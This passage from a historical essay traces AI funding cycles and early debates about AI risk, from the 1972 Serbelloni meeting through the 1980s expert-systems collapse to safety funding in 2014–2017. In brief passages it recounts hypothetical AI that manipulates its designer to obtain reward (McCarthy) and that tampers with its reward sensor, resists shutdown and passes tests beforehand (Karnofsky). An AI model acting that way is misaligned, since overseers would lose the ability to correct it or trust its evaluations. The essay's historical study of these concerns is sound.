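Haigh argues that there was no general decline. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 23% a year during the supposed winter, compared with about 19% a year before it. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in English-language writing through the 1970s.

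These figures are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but not of what funders believed, because students could join SIGART even while officials in Washington were rejecting proposals. Haigh accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered, and points out that their staff and graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. The memory of an AI winter may therefore come largely from them.

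The funding evidence does not show a collapse even at most of those laboratories. The National Research Council found in *Funding a Revolution* that ARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" when the agency became more demanding. Project MAC, the MIT computing project that ARPA began funding in the 1960s, spent about $770,000 a year on AI, roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget. The speech programme, which began two years after the Mansfield amendment, cost nearly four times as much a year, though ARPA divided the money among several groups. *Funding a Revolution* relies mainly on published accounts and interviews and has no yearly totals for each laboratory in the 1970s, so it could have missed a brief dip.

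Haigh is probably right about the field as a whole, but some places within it did go through the winter that people remember. Edinburgh lost support for its basic research, SRI lost robotics money, and the speech groups lost a project they had expected. In Britain, Michie had the most to lose, and he was also trying to organise a discussion of the dangers of AI.

### The Serbelloni meeting

In August 1970, Michie began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation about such a meeting. His case for funding relied on a paper by his former colleague Gregory, who thought the most important questions concerned the ethics of responsibility. Gregory used the example of a machine that acted as a judge. He thought nobody could settle whether to allow one by adding up good and bad outcomes, because the question was a moral one.

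Michie was first concerned with the threats of unemployment, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and "military dangers", and he intended to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". The title became "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research" as the meeting's scope widened to include benefits. Powell considers the change significant because it moved attention from what researchers ought to do to what might happen.

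Most of the ten participants came from a small circle. Seven worked for American or Japanese employers, among them Stanford, Xerox and IBM. Only Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came from outside computing, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". The background papers included a 1966 article in which Jack Good, Michie's friend from wartime codebreaking, raised the possibility that an "ultraintelligent machine" would make the human race redundant. They also included an essay on the social effects of computers by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Two of the other papers did not mention social effects. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

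Even so, the group produced a specific list of dangers. Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the discussion, and Michie published a summary in *Nature* the following February. Together they give these risks and remedies:

| Risk | Remedies discussed |
|---|---|
| People lose control of systems too complex to understand, including networks that run a city and disregard human values | Audits of computer programs; research on programs that can interpret other programs and systems; programs to teach users |
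| "Political megalomaniacs" use intelligent machines | State monitoring and control of access to large databases; monitoring at critical points in society |
| People lose freedom as machines take over decisions | None reported |
| Democracies become tyrannical through better surveillance, persuasion and coercion | None reported |
| Ruthless international competition in machine intelligence | None reported |

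Most of the remedies were technical. The main political one, state monitoring of databases, could have made the surveillance risk worse. Neither account includes a remedy for competition between countries, the danger that researchers could have done least about on their own. The group also discussed people merging with computers to form "mixed societies", but could not agree whether this was a risk or a benefit, so they listed it as neither.

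The participants jointly acknowledged that computing was having increasingly important social consequences, but they proposed no action, saying that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

### McCarthy's case for waiting

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had explained two months earlier why he thought policy could wait. Powell's list of participants places McCarthy at MIT, but McCarthy's letter to Michie of April 21, 1972 is on Stanford computer science letterhead, and the National Research Council records that he had moved to Stanford in 1963. Powell also corrects an earlier history in which McCarthy refused to attend the meeting. He did attend, although he ended the letter by warning that "we may just waste each other's time".

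McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He thought this might take anywhere from five to five hundred years, because nobody had yet made the necessary discoveries. He expected any equality between people and machines to be brief, because a machine that matched a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

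He was optimistic about controlling AI. He argued that machines would not want freedom or power unless someone deliberately programmed them to imitate human motives, and that it would be easier and better to build machines that advise people how to reach a goal within stated limits. He thought policy on machines at or above human level could wait, because anyone who understood AI well enough to build it would also know much more about its consequences. People could even ask the machine what would happen under each policy for its use.

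McCarthy's letter itself shows the weakness in this argument. He described another way to build AI, a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements, and thought it could be dangerous. A machine that learned to make its designer press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy dismissed the risk for the time being because existing attempts were too primitive. But if that approach succeeded first, AI would become capable without people having the understanding he was relying on, and a machine that controlled its designer would be a poor source of policy advice. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic approach of McCarthy's generation for neural networks.

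Waiting for knowledge also faces the dilemma that Collingridge later described, and McCarthy's range of dates makes it worse. Someone who is sure that powerful AI is a century away loses little by postponing the subject, but anyone who thinks it might take only five years has to rely on the warning coming early enough to use.

### What other researchers expected

Michie's poll of computer scientists, also taken in 1972, shows that it was common to think there was time. Respondents chose dates between five and fifty years away for several developments, including machines with adult human intelligence. Hardly any expected such machines within twenty years. Respondents were divided over the risk of an eventual takeover, and a few called it "overwhelming", the strongest option. Most also expected machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

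Michie wrote that he could only record samples of opinion because there was no objective basis for predicting progress. His respondents worked in or near the field, a problem shared by later surveys of experts. He gave the Serbelloni participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days of the meeting. Comparing the answers might have shown whether five days of discussion changed anyone's mind, but Powell reports no results.

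Lighthill's criticism does not seem to have lowered researchers' expectations much. In August 1973 Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum presented *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* at a conference at Stanford. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Powell quotes their finding of a "strong mood of optimism" among the experts. Michie later made the paper the only preliminary reading for a proposed Edinburgh course on machine intelligence and society.

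### Why nothing followed

Michie tried for years to continue the discussion. He asked for £4,000 to run a two-year study with the same group and additional witnesses on education and politics, although Balfour warned him that the other participants showed "rather little support". He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find the money and participants. He invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, who became a cabinet minister in 1974. He also raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed the Edinburgh course.

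Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it to threats to funding and the researchers' own optimism about AI. The funding explanation is plausible for Michie, who expected Lighthill's report. He wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". A list of AI's benefits would have been useful to him.

This explanation works less well for the rest of the group. The Science Research Council did not employ or supervise the seven participants from American and Japanese institutions, and ARPA's payments to Stanford stayed steady. Powell notes that American academics also worried about funding, but McCarthy's letter does not mention money and gives a detailed argument for waiting. It is also consistent to list possible dangers and then decide that it is too soon to act on them. The scientists in Michie's poll placed human-level machines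 so far off that most of them would have had an honest reason to think it was too soon.

Later events also count against the idea that fear for funding silenced the debate. Michie was in the most danger, yet he persisted longest, while more secure colleagues lost interest. A general decline of AI cannot explain their indifference either, because SIGART's membership nearly tripled in the years when Michie could not arrange a second meeting. His £4,000 was a small sum for a field in which ARPA was spending $3 million a year on speech alone. Lack of money may have stopped particular meetings, but indifference seems to have been the larger obstacle.

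The participants also had a motive that didn't depend on funding cuts. The dangers they were considering might have justified limits on their own research, and Powell finds that they largely refused to contemplate such limits. A sincere belief that it was too early to act would have led them to the same conclusion as a wish to be left alone, and the documents aren't enough to tell which motive was at work. The funding threat probably changed what Michie put on the agenda. There is less reason to think it caused the group's decision to do nothing, because the members had enough other reasons to decide that.

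### Weizenbaum's criticism

Criticism of AI continued through the funding cuts, but it came from an individual. Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, within the years usually given for the AI winter. He condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to ask what their work would do to humanity. He did not need a research grant to write the book, and he was a professor at one of the universities where ARPA funding had held up.

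Weizenbaum's criticism also depended less than the Serbelloni agenda on what people believed machines could do. The essay that Michie had circulated in 1972 dealt with the side effects of computers and how they changed people's idea of themselves. Computers could do that kind of harm without human-level intelligence, so an official who had stopped believing in thinking robots had just as much reason to listen. People who worried mainly about a future takeover had a harder case to make, because each disappointing laboratory result made their subject look less urgent.

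The critics and the researchers stayed divided after Weizenbaum's book. McCarthy wrote a hostile review. Michie had spent several years trying to get his colleagues to discuss the social effects of their work, but in his own review he complained of "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

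## What the archives show about the collapse of the late 1980s

### The expert-systems boom

By the early 1980s AI researchers had a product to sell, the expert system. This is a program that imitates a specialist in one narrow field, such as blood infections, by applying rules that programmers work out in interviews with people who do the job. The programmers run the rules on test cases, trace each mistake to the rule that caused it, and correct it with the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had built DENDRAL, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a good professional. Haigh describes the boom in the Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The best-known system was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. The first version had 480 rules, and the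 company said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Few people took this as a sign that human-level machines were close. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, concluded that the excitement was mainly about profitable systems for narrow tasks. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI had found only three from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated from the growth of computer power. The rise in expectations in the early 1980s therefore gave officials reason to worry about who would build useful machines first, but little reason to worry about losing control of them.

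### Fear of Japan

In October 1981 Japan invited about 90 foreign scientists to a conference in Tokyo and announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Other countries could have joined, but they were mindful of Japan's lead in consumer electronics and started their own programmes (Rosenberg, 1988, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*).

Feigenbaum led the American campaign for a reply. In a book written with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, he warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government spent heavily on expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The New York Review of Books pointed out in its review that he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

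Robert Trappl, an AI researcher in Vienna, listed the sums that governments and companies had promised by the middle of the decade in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986):

| Programme | Money (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | $45 million for the first three years |
| An AI project at MCC, a consortium of American companies | $15 million a year for ten years |
| US Department of Defense research, mostly on AI | $600 million requested |
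| Britain's Alvey programme, with AI as one of four main areas | $300 million |
| West German research on pattern recognition and knowledge processing | $50 million |
| The European Community's ESPRIT programme, covering five areas of information technology | $1.5 billion |

Japan's initial budget was $15 million a year, the same as one project at MCC. Much of the European money was for computing in general, so the table overstates what governments spent on AI. Even so, those alarmed by Japan's programme responded by spending far more than Japan had initially budgeted.

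The largest American reply was the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, as ARPA was now called. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. The planners wanted applications that would intrigue the military services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The National Research Council records that about 60% of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

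This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, but it was a window for spending. Japan was the problem, expert systems were the ready-made solution, and Feigenbaum was the policy entrepreneur. Neither the programmers' employers nor their governments had a comparable reason to slow down, and anyone who proposed it would have had to explain why Japan should be allowed to win. Even hostile comment was often about money. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984), a message to an online AI discussion group, reports that Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, criticised the DARPA programme in March 1984 as misdirected economic policy.

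### The warning of 1984

Some researchers expected trouble while funding was still coming in. At the American AI association's 1984 conference in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel whose transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case five years away in which DARPA's vehicles fail to move, the Japanese government gives up, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers then rename their projects. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott said he did not think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it", though people often quote the passage as a prophecy.

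The panel disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank of Yale thought it would. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced little, he expected company presidents to complain to the top of the Pentagon. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought the government would maintain and probably increase its funding.

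### What fell, and when

Part of the collapse had little to do with AI's capabilities. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved quickly and soon destroyed the market for these machines. Customers could stop buying them without losing confidence in AI.

Expert systems did disappoint the companies that bought them. Companies had wanted to replace scarce specialists, then found that they had to hire different specialists to maintain the systems. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. The systems were also brittle, in John McCarthy's word, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. But customers kept using some of them, and the National Research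 Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use.

At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle. This is often taken as the moment when government money ran out, but federal spending on AI research was still rising:

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
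| Of which Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Of which DARPA's basic research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

These figures are the National Research Council's, with the Strategic Computing row calculated from them by subtraction. Ohlander was right about the first four years. Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by about a fifth in 1987 and recovered the next year, which looks more like a tight budget than a loss of faith in AI. Haigh names general budget cuts under President Reagan as one reason DARPA scaled back. The 1988 fall in DARPA's spending on basic research is harder to explain by tight budgets, because its spending on applied AI rose by more than that amount.

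DARPA's next move looks more like a judgement about AI. It shifted its computer research towards high-performance computing, which uses very fast machines for numerical problems such as modelling the weather. A general cut would have reduced both kinds of work. Strategic Computing still cost about $1 billion by 1993, as planned, so DARPA seems to have kept the programme's budget but changed its purpose. But it did not reject all AI work. Speech recognition made good progress, and the vehicle research DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

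It is less clear that anyone at DARPA changed their mind, since an agency can go from optimism to doubt because its optimists leave. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the main history of the programme, includes a list of officials which shows that Jack Schwartz replaced the AI researcher Saul Amarel as head of the computing office in November 1987, just before the vehicle project ended. DARPA had four directors, one of them acting, between mid-1985 and mid-1988.

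DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then withdrew the money because a new office head reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. They never got complete access to DARPA's records, and found better documents in the attics and garages of former employees.

Outside DARPA, opinion changed at different speeds. In September 1988, nine months after the vehicle project ended, Rosenberg wrote that AI had "well and truly arrived". Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that by 1993 the field's main American scientific society was worrying about an AI winter. English-language writing mentioned AI much less during the 1990s, but US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Changes in patent rules account for some of that increase, but companies were evidently still using AI techniques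 after the term became less popular.

### Critics who thought AI would not work

Critics were now organised, unlike in 1973. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 on a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, among people worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs the group's history from archives and interviews. Members debated whether to tell the public that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the second, technical argument, which became the group's usual approach.

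In 1984 Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman applied it to Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that any computer system, including an AI system, may behave inappropriately in a situation its designers did not foresee, so people should not use AI systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. The computing magazine *Computers and People* published an assessment by the same three in 1985.

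CPSR was making a safety argument, but its concern was almost the reverse of Michie and Jack Good's. They feared machines too capable to control, while CPSR feared that generals would trust machines that were not capable enough. Someone could accept CPSR's case completely and still think human-level AI was centuries away.

CPSR wanted limits on how the armed forces used computers, but found little support in its own profession. DARPA's managers had long funded computer science, and many researchers saw the programme as a chance to transform their field. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jonathan Jacky, who wrote against the programme at the time, recalls "blustering responses" from the Defense Department and evasions from computer scientists (Jacky, 2023). Jacky was a party to the dispute, but the researchers plainly had money at stake. CPSR also had no bill to offer Congress,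 so in Kingdon's terms it had a problem but no proposal. Its rules as a non-profit kept it from lobbying for specific legislation in its early years, so it relied on newsletters, talks and a touring slide show.

The critics got much more attention when they turned to missile defence. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which opponents called "Star Wars", in March 1983. It was a separate programme with a similar name, meant to destroy Soviet missiles automatically, and it cost $22 billion over eight years. David Parnas, a software specialist at the University of Victoria, joined its advisory panel and resigned in 1985. In his letter, he wrote that the system's stated goals "cannot be attained" and described "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings.

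Parnas and CPSR made much the same technical case. The software would be too large and complicated for anyone to be sure it was free of serious errors, and nobody could test it properly, because the only realistic test was a nuclear attack. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. His argument also did not depend much on AI, which was only one part of the planned system. That autumn, four prominent computer scientists debated the question at MIT, and the national press covered the debate. The government kept spending on the system but never built it.

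In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, called expert systems the first real commercial products of 25 years of AI research. It also found "several serious weaknesses" that only "fundamental breakthroughs" could fix. CPSR was saying much the same about reliability, but legislators had no reason to think the office was against the military. Federal AI spending still rose by 60% the following year. The office had given Congress a sober estimate of what AI could do, but that estimate did not specify what to forbid.

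### The academic debate

A few academics considered more than weapons. Trappl wrote that AI researchers were wondering whether their position had become uncomfortably like Robert Oppenheimer's on the atomic bomb project. He persuaded Austria's science ministry to pay for a study of AI's effects that aimed to avoid "potential damage" and encourage useful research. He invited researchers from both sides of the Cold War to a three-day meeting near Vienna.

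Michie had never managed to get a grant like the ministry's for a second meeting after Serbelloni. The two events were otherwise alike. Trappl invited only AI researchers, accepting the risk of "overspecialization and omissions" so that they could argue from shared knowledge. He planned a later conference with sociologists, political scientists and decision-makers. The published papers predate that conference, so they cannot show whether any decision-maker took notice.

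At the 1984 panel, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop said that if physicists were expected to worry about arms control, AI researchers should take some kind of position on the human effects of their work. He thought the public's fears of unemployment and surveillance had some basis and were as strong as its inflated hopes. Schank spoke next and said that what the general public believed made no difference. He was worried about what big business believed, because he thought that influenced what the government chose to fund.

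In 1988 Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called for a major research programme on AI's effects and for researchers to speak openly about their work. He discussed jobs, privacy and who would make decisions, and treated machine takeover mainly as a theme of science fiction. His most original concern was that employers and armies would install systems that only partly worked, before researchers had solved the hard problems, and that people would have to adapt to their defects. He quoted the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who argued that computers which take instructions in ordinary English would always react unpredictably to ambiguous sentences. Pullum thought them safe only for harmless jobs such as looking things up, never for controlling a system directly.

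Rosenberg also cited the Iranian airliner that an American warship with highly advanced electronics had shot down that summer. He did not show that AI was involved, but the example supports a more general worry, which CPSR shared, about relying on complicated equipment in battle.

### Did the collapse hurt the critics or help them?

CPSR's membership fell from 3,100 in 1988–89 to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995, as we would expect if the AI winter took away the audience for warnings about AI. But the peak came after DARPA had abandoned the vehicle, and Finn and DuPont attribute the decline to the ending of the Cold War, the loss of foundation grants, and many founders leaving or becoming less active. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group campaigning for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. The money probably saved CPSR from financial collapse,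 and it helped move the organization away from work on weapons.

Members' letters from the time also point to the Cold War. In 1991 Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk, and thought it wrong to assume that "current world events" had ended interest in computers in critical systems, particularly military ones. He was arguing with colleagues who thought the danger of war had passed, and does not seem to have been answering anyone who thought AI had failed and so needed no watching. Terry Winograd, another long-standing member, complained that lawyers were producing most of CPSR's civil liberties work and that their arguments were legal and social, not technical.

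The critics had argued all along that AI was unreliable, and events bore them out on the vehicle and on missile defence, but there is no sign that the collapse gave them influence. Neither Haigh nor Finn and DuPont report that DARPA dropped the vehicle because of anything CPSR wrote. CPSR also grew fastest while official confidence was high, when there were expensive plans to oppose. When DARPA cancelled a project for its own reasons, the critics got part of what they wanted, but no rule prevented DARPA from trying again when the technology improved.

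CPSR's clearest success concerned the FBI's national crime database, which the FBI planned to upgrade with a feature for tracking people, including some who had not been charged with a crime. In 1988 CPSR reported that the system would threaten privacy, and argued that it was unreliable and might wrongly flag people. The FBI dropped the tracking feature. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president, later wrote that the report had received public credit for the decision, though he was an interested party. Still, the case suited this kind of argument because officials were about to put a particular system into use and could remove one part without giving up the rest.

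On balance, the end of the Cold War explains more of what happened to these critics than the AI winter does. Lower belief in AI made their technical argument easier to accept but less urgent. An argument that machines are unreliable also gets weaker if the machines improve. Rosenberg's concerns about privacy and work were less vulnerable to this, because they applied whether AI succeeded fully or only partly.

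Much of this is uncertain because the record is thin. The Cold War ended within a few years of the AI boom, so a single organisation's membership is not enough to separate their effects. The yearly federal figures stop in 1988. The next figures are for a DARPA budget that included basic AI research along with other work, and that budget fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. There are no figures for 1989 and 1990, when the largest cuts may have come. Muehlhauser knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when to expect human-level AI, so nobody can say how far the collapse changed their long-term expectations. DARPA's files are only partly open to its own historians, so it is impossible to tell whether the managers who ended the vehicle project read CPSR's criticism and ignored it, or never read it.

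## What grant and government records show about 2014 to 2017

By 2014 people worried about dangerous AI had organisations with regular budgets, which Michie never managed to get. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all the work on preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent machines, and together they spent only $1.75 million that year. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject and were spending about $6.6 million. These estimates come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), which has the best yearly figures for the period.

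The order of events suggests that AlphaGo's victory over the South Korean Go champion Lee Se-dol in March 2016 did not cause this growth, although the match fell in the middle of it.

### What came before AlphaGo

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico to discuss safety; Elon Musk gives $10 million for research grants |
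| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |
| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Se-dol by four games to one** |
| May 2016 | The foundation Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority; the White House announces workshops on AI |
| June 2016 | Researchers publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley |
| September 2016 | Large technology companies form the Partnership on AI |
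| January 2017 | Researchers and executives agree on 23 principles at Asilomar in California |

Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, argued that people might not be able to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit, organised the Puerto Rico meeting and distributed Musk's money. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI safely.

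Several later steps grew out of these earlier ones. Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's 2015 grants before it made AI risk a priority, and it then paid for most of the new centre at Berkeley. OpenAI staff wrote *Concrete Problems* with researchers from Google, Stanford and Berkeley. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* says OpenAI's safety work accelerated in 2016, but OpenAI was founded three months before AlphaGo won. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a later count of research events, shows very few until 2012 or 2013 and a jump from 2015 to 2017. The count partly reflects how thoroughly its compilers collected events, so the timing is more reliable than the size of the jump.

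AlphaGo therefore did not start the growth of safety work, but a broader rise in confidence about AI may have. In his November 2016 Senate testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, the OpenAI co-founder traced the boom to 2012, when a neural network won a competition to identify the contents of photographs. The National Science and Technology Council recorded that the best system's error rate in that competition fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. So researchers had several years to revise their opinions before most other people heard of AlphaGo.

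### Spending on safety

Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of human extinction, or something comparably bad, from superintelligent machines. The series, which AI Impacts republished, leaves out near-term AI policy work, as well as ordinary computer science that might also make AI safer, such as methods for proving that software works correctly.

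| Millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
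| Growth on the year before | | 87% | 100% | 39% |

Spending grew 87% in 2015, the year before AlphaGo's victory, and 100% in 2016. AlphaGo probably explains little of even that small difference. Universities account for $1.22 million of the $3.28 million increase in 2016, and most of their money came from grants that FLI had awarded in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent none of it in 2015 and 37% in 2016, because money takes months to get through university bureaucracies. Without the universities, spending grew 63% in 2016, slower than the year before.

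An AlphaGo effect is more plausible at the companies, since DeepMind built the program and was hiring safety researchers. But Farquhar estimated company spending by asking around about who worked on safety and assuming $300,000 per person, so the 2016 figure represents about five people. Most of DeepMind's recruits arrived at the very end of that year. Several researchers also moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from universities and non-profits. Because companies paid more, these moves raised total spending even if the amount of research stayed the same.

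The forecast for 2017 is a loose guess. Farquhar also gives a higher figure of $10.5 million, partly by allowing for training in reasoning, which would make the growth rate 60%. In March 2017, a month after Farquhar's article appeared, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. That is $10 million a year, about as much as Farquhar had expected the whole field to spend in 2017. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Open Philanthropy's grant records list the full sum on the date of the award, while Farquhar tried to count money when people spent it, and only the part that went to safety. OpenAI also did a great deal of other research.

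In *Funding of AI Research*, AI Impacts provisionally estimates that investors' deals with AI start-ups came to about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50% a year. Spending on AI safety was growing faster but was far smaller, at about $1.30 for every $1,000 that investors put into start-ups.

### Why Open Philanthropy joined

Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article on its plans, notes that it had moved AI risk near the top of its list of causes that year. Open Philanthropy announced the change seven weeks after AlphaGo's victory, so of the large decisions in this period, it is the most likely to have been influenced by AlphaGo.

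Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, explained the reasons at length. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The follow-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance of such AI within twenty years. An earlier Open Philanthropy page had said only that it seemed plausible for machines to do many or all human mental tasks this century. The later estimate is compatible with that statement but implies much more urgency.

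Karnofsky had long thought the cause important and neglected. His main doubt was whether useful work could be done so far in advance, since future AI might be too different from present systems for today's research to apply. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the new estimate of a 10% chance within twenty years, since current research is more likely to apply to AI that arrives soon. The other was a series of conversations that convinced him there were already technical problems worth working on. His example was a system that learns by maximising a reward, like the one DeepMind had built that learned to play Atari games by maximising the score. A much more capable system might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to shut it down or repair it. It might also pass every test beforehand, because it would not yet have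 been capable enough to find this strategy.

The decision therefore resulted partly from higher expectations of AI capability, though Karnofsky did not attribute that change to AlphaGo. Another reason was that Musk, who had supplied most of the money for FLI's grants, was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. At first Open Philanthropy mainly committed its senior staff's time, because few organisations were ready to take large grants.

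To check its views, the foundation asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were sceptics declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject.

### South Korea and China

AlphaGo had a much clearer effect in South Korea. On March 14, with one game still to play, the trade ministry met with outside experts to discuss AI. According to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, the ministry planned to raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. On March 17, two days after the last game, the government said it would spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on the AI industry by 2020, more than a hundred times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. President Park Geun-hye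 called AlphaGo a wake-up call at a meeting that HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes as hastily arranged.

The government had such a programme ready in two days because the science ministry was already working on an AI research institute and decided to speed it up, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The plan hardly addressed safety. The trade ministry promised a committee to deal with ethical problems and workers' fears for their jobs, but it also promised to "drastically ease regulations", and Park wanted to overhaul them too. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* attributes the government's new industrial strategy for AI to soaring public attention. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* later thought South Korea was still well behind China and the United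 States despite the money.

People could interpret the same facts very differently. For example, the ETNews article says Musk invested $10 million in AI research at MIT, and presents this as evidence of fierce competition to dominate AI. This is almost certainly a garbled account of his gift to FLI, which had founders at MIT. The gift was meant to make AI safer.

The link to AlphaGo is weaker in China. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goal was for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It came sixteen months after Lee's defeat, so many other things could have prompted it, including the American reports of 2016. The plan also called for a first set of AI laws, ethical standards and ways to assess safety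 by 2025, but these were intentions that bound nobody in 2017.

### The White House reports

In early May 2016, the White House announced four public workshops on AI, a report and a subcommittee to follow progress in the field. In a statement reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, attributed the new interest in AI to "a series of breakthroughs" and did not name AlphaGo. He also wrote that existing AI was nothing like general human intelligence, so the announcement is poor evidence that officials had changed their minds about how soon AI would reach that level.

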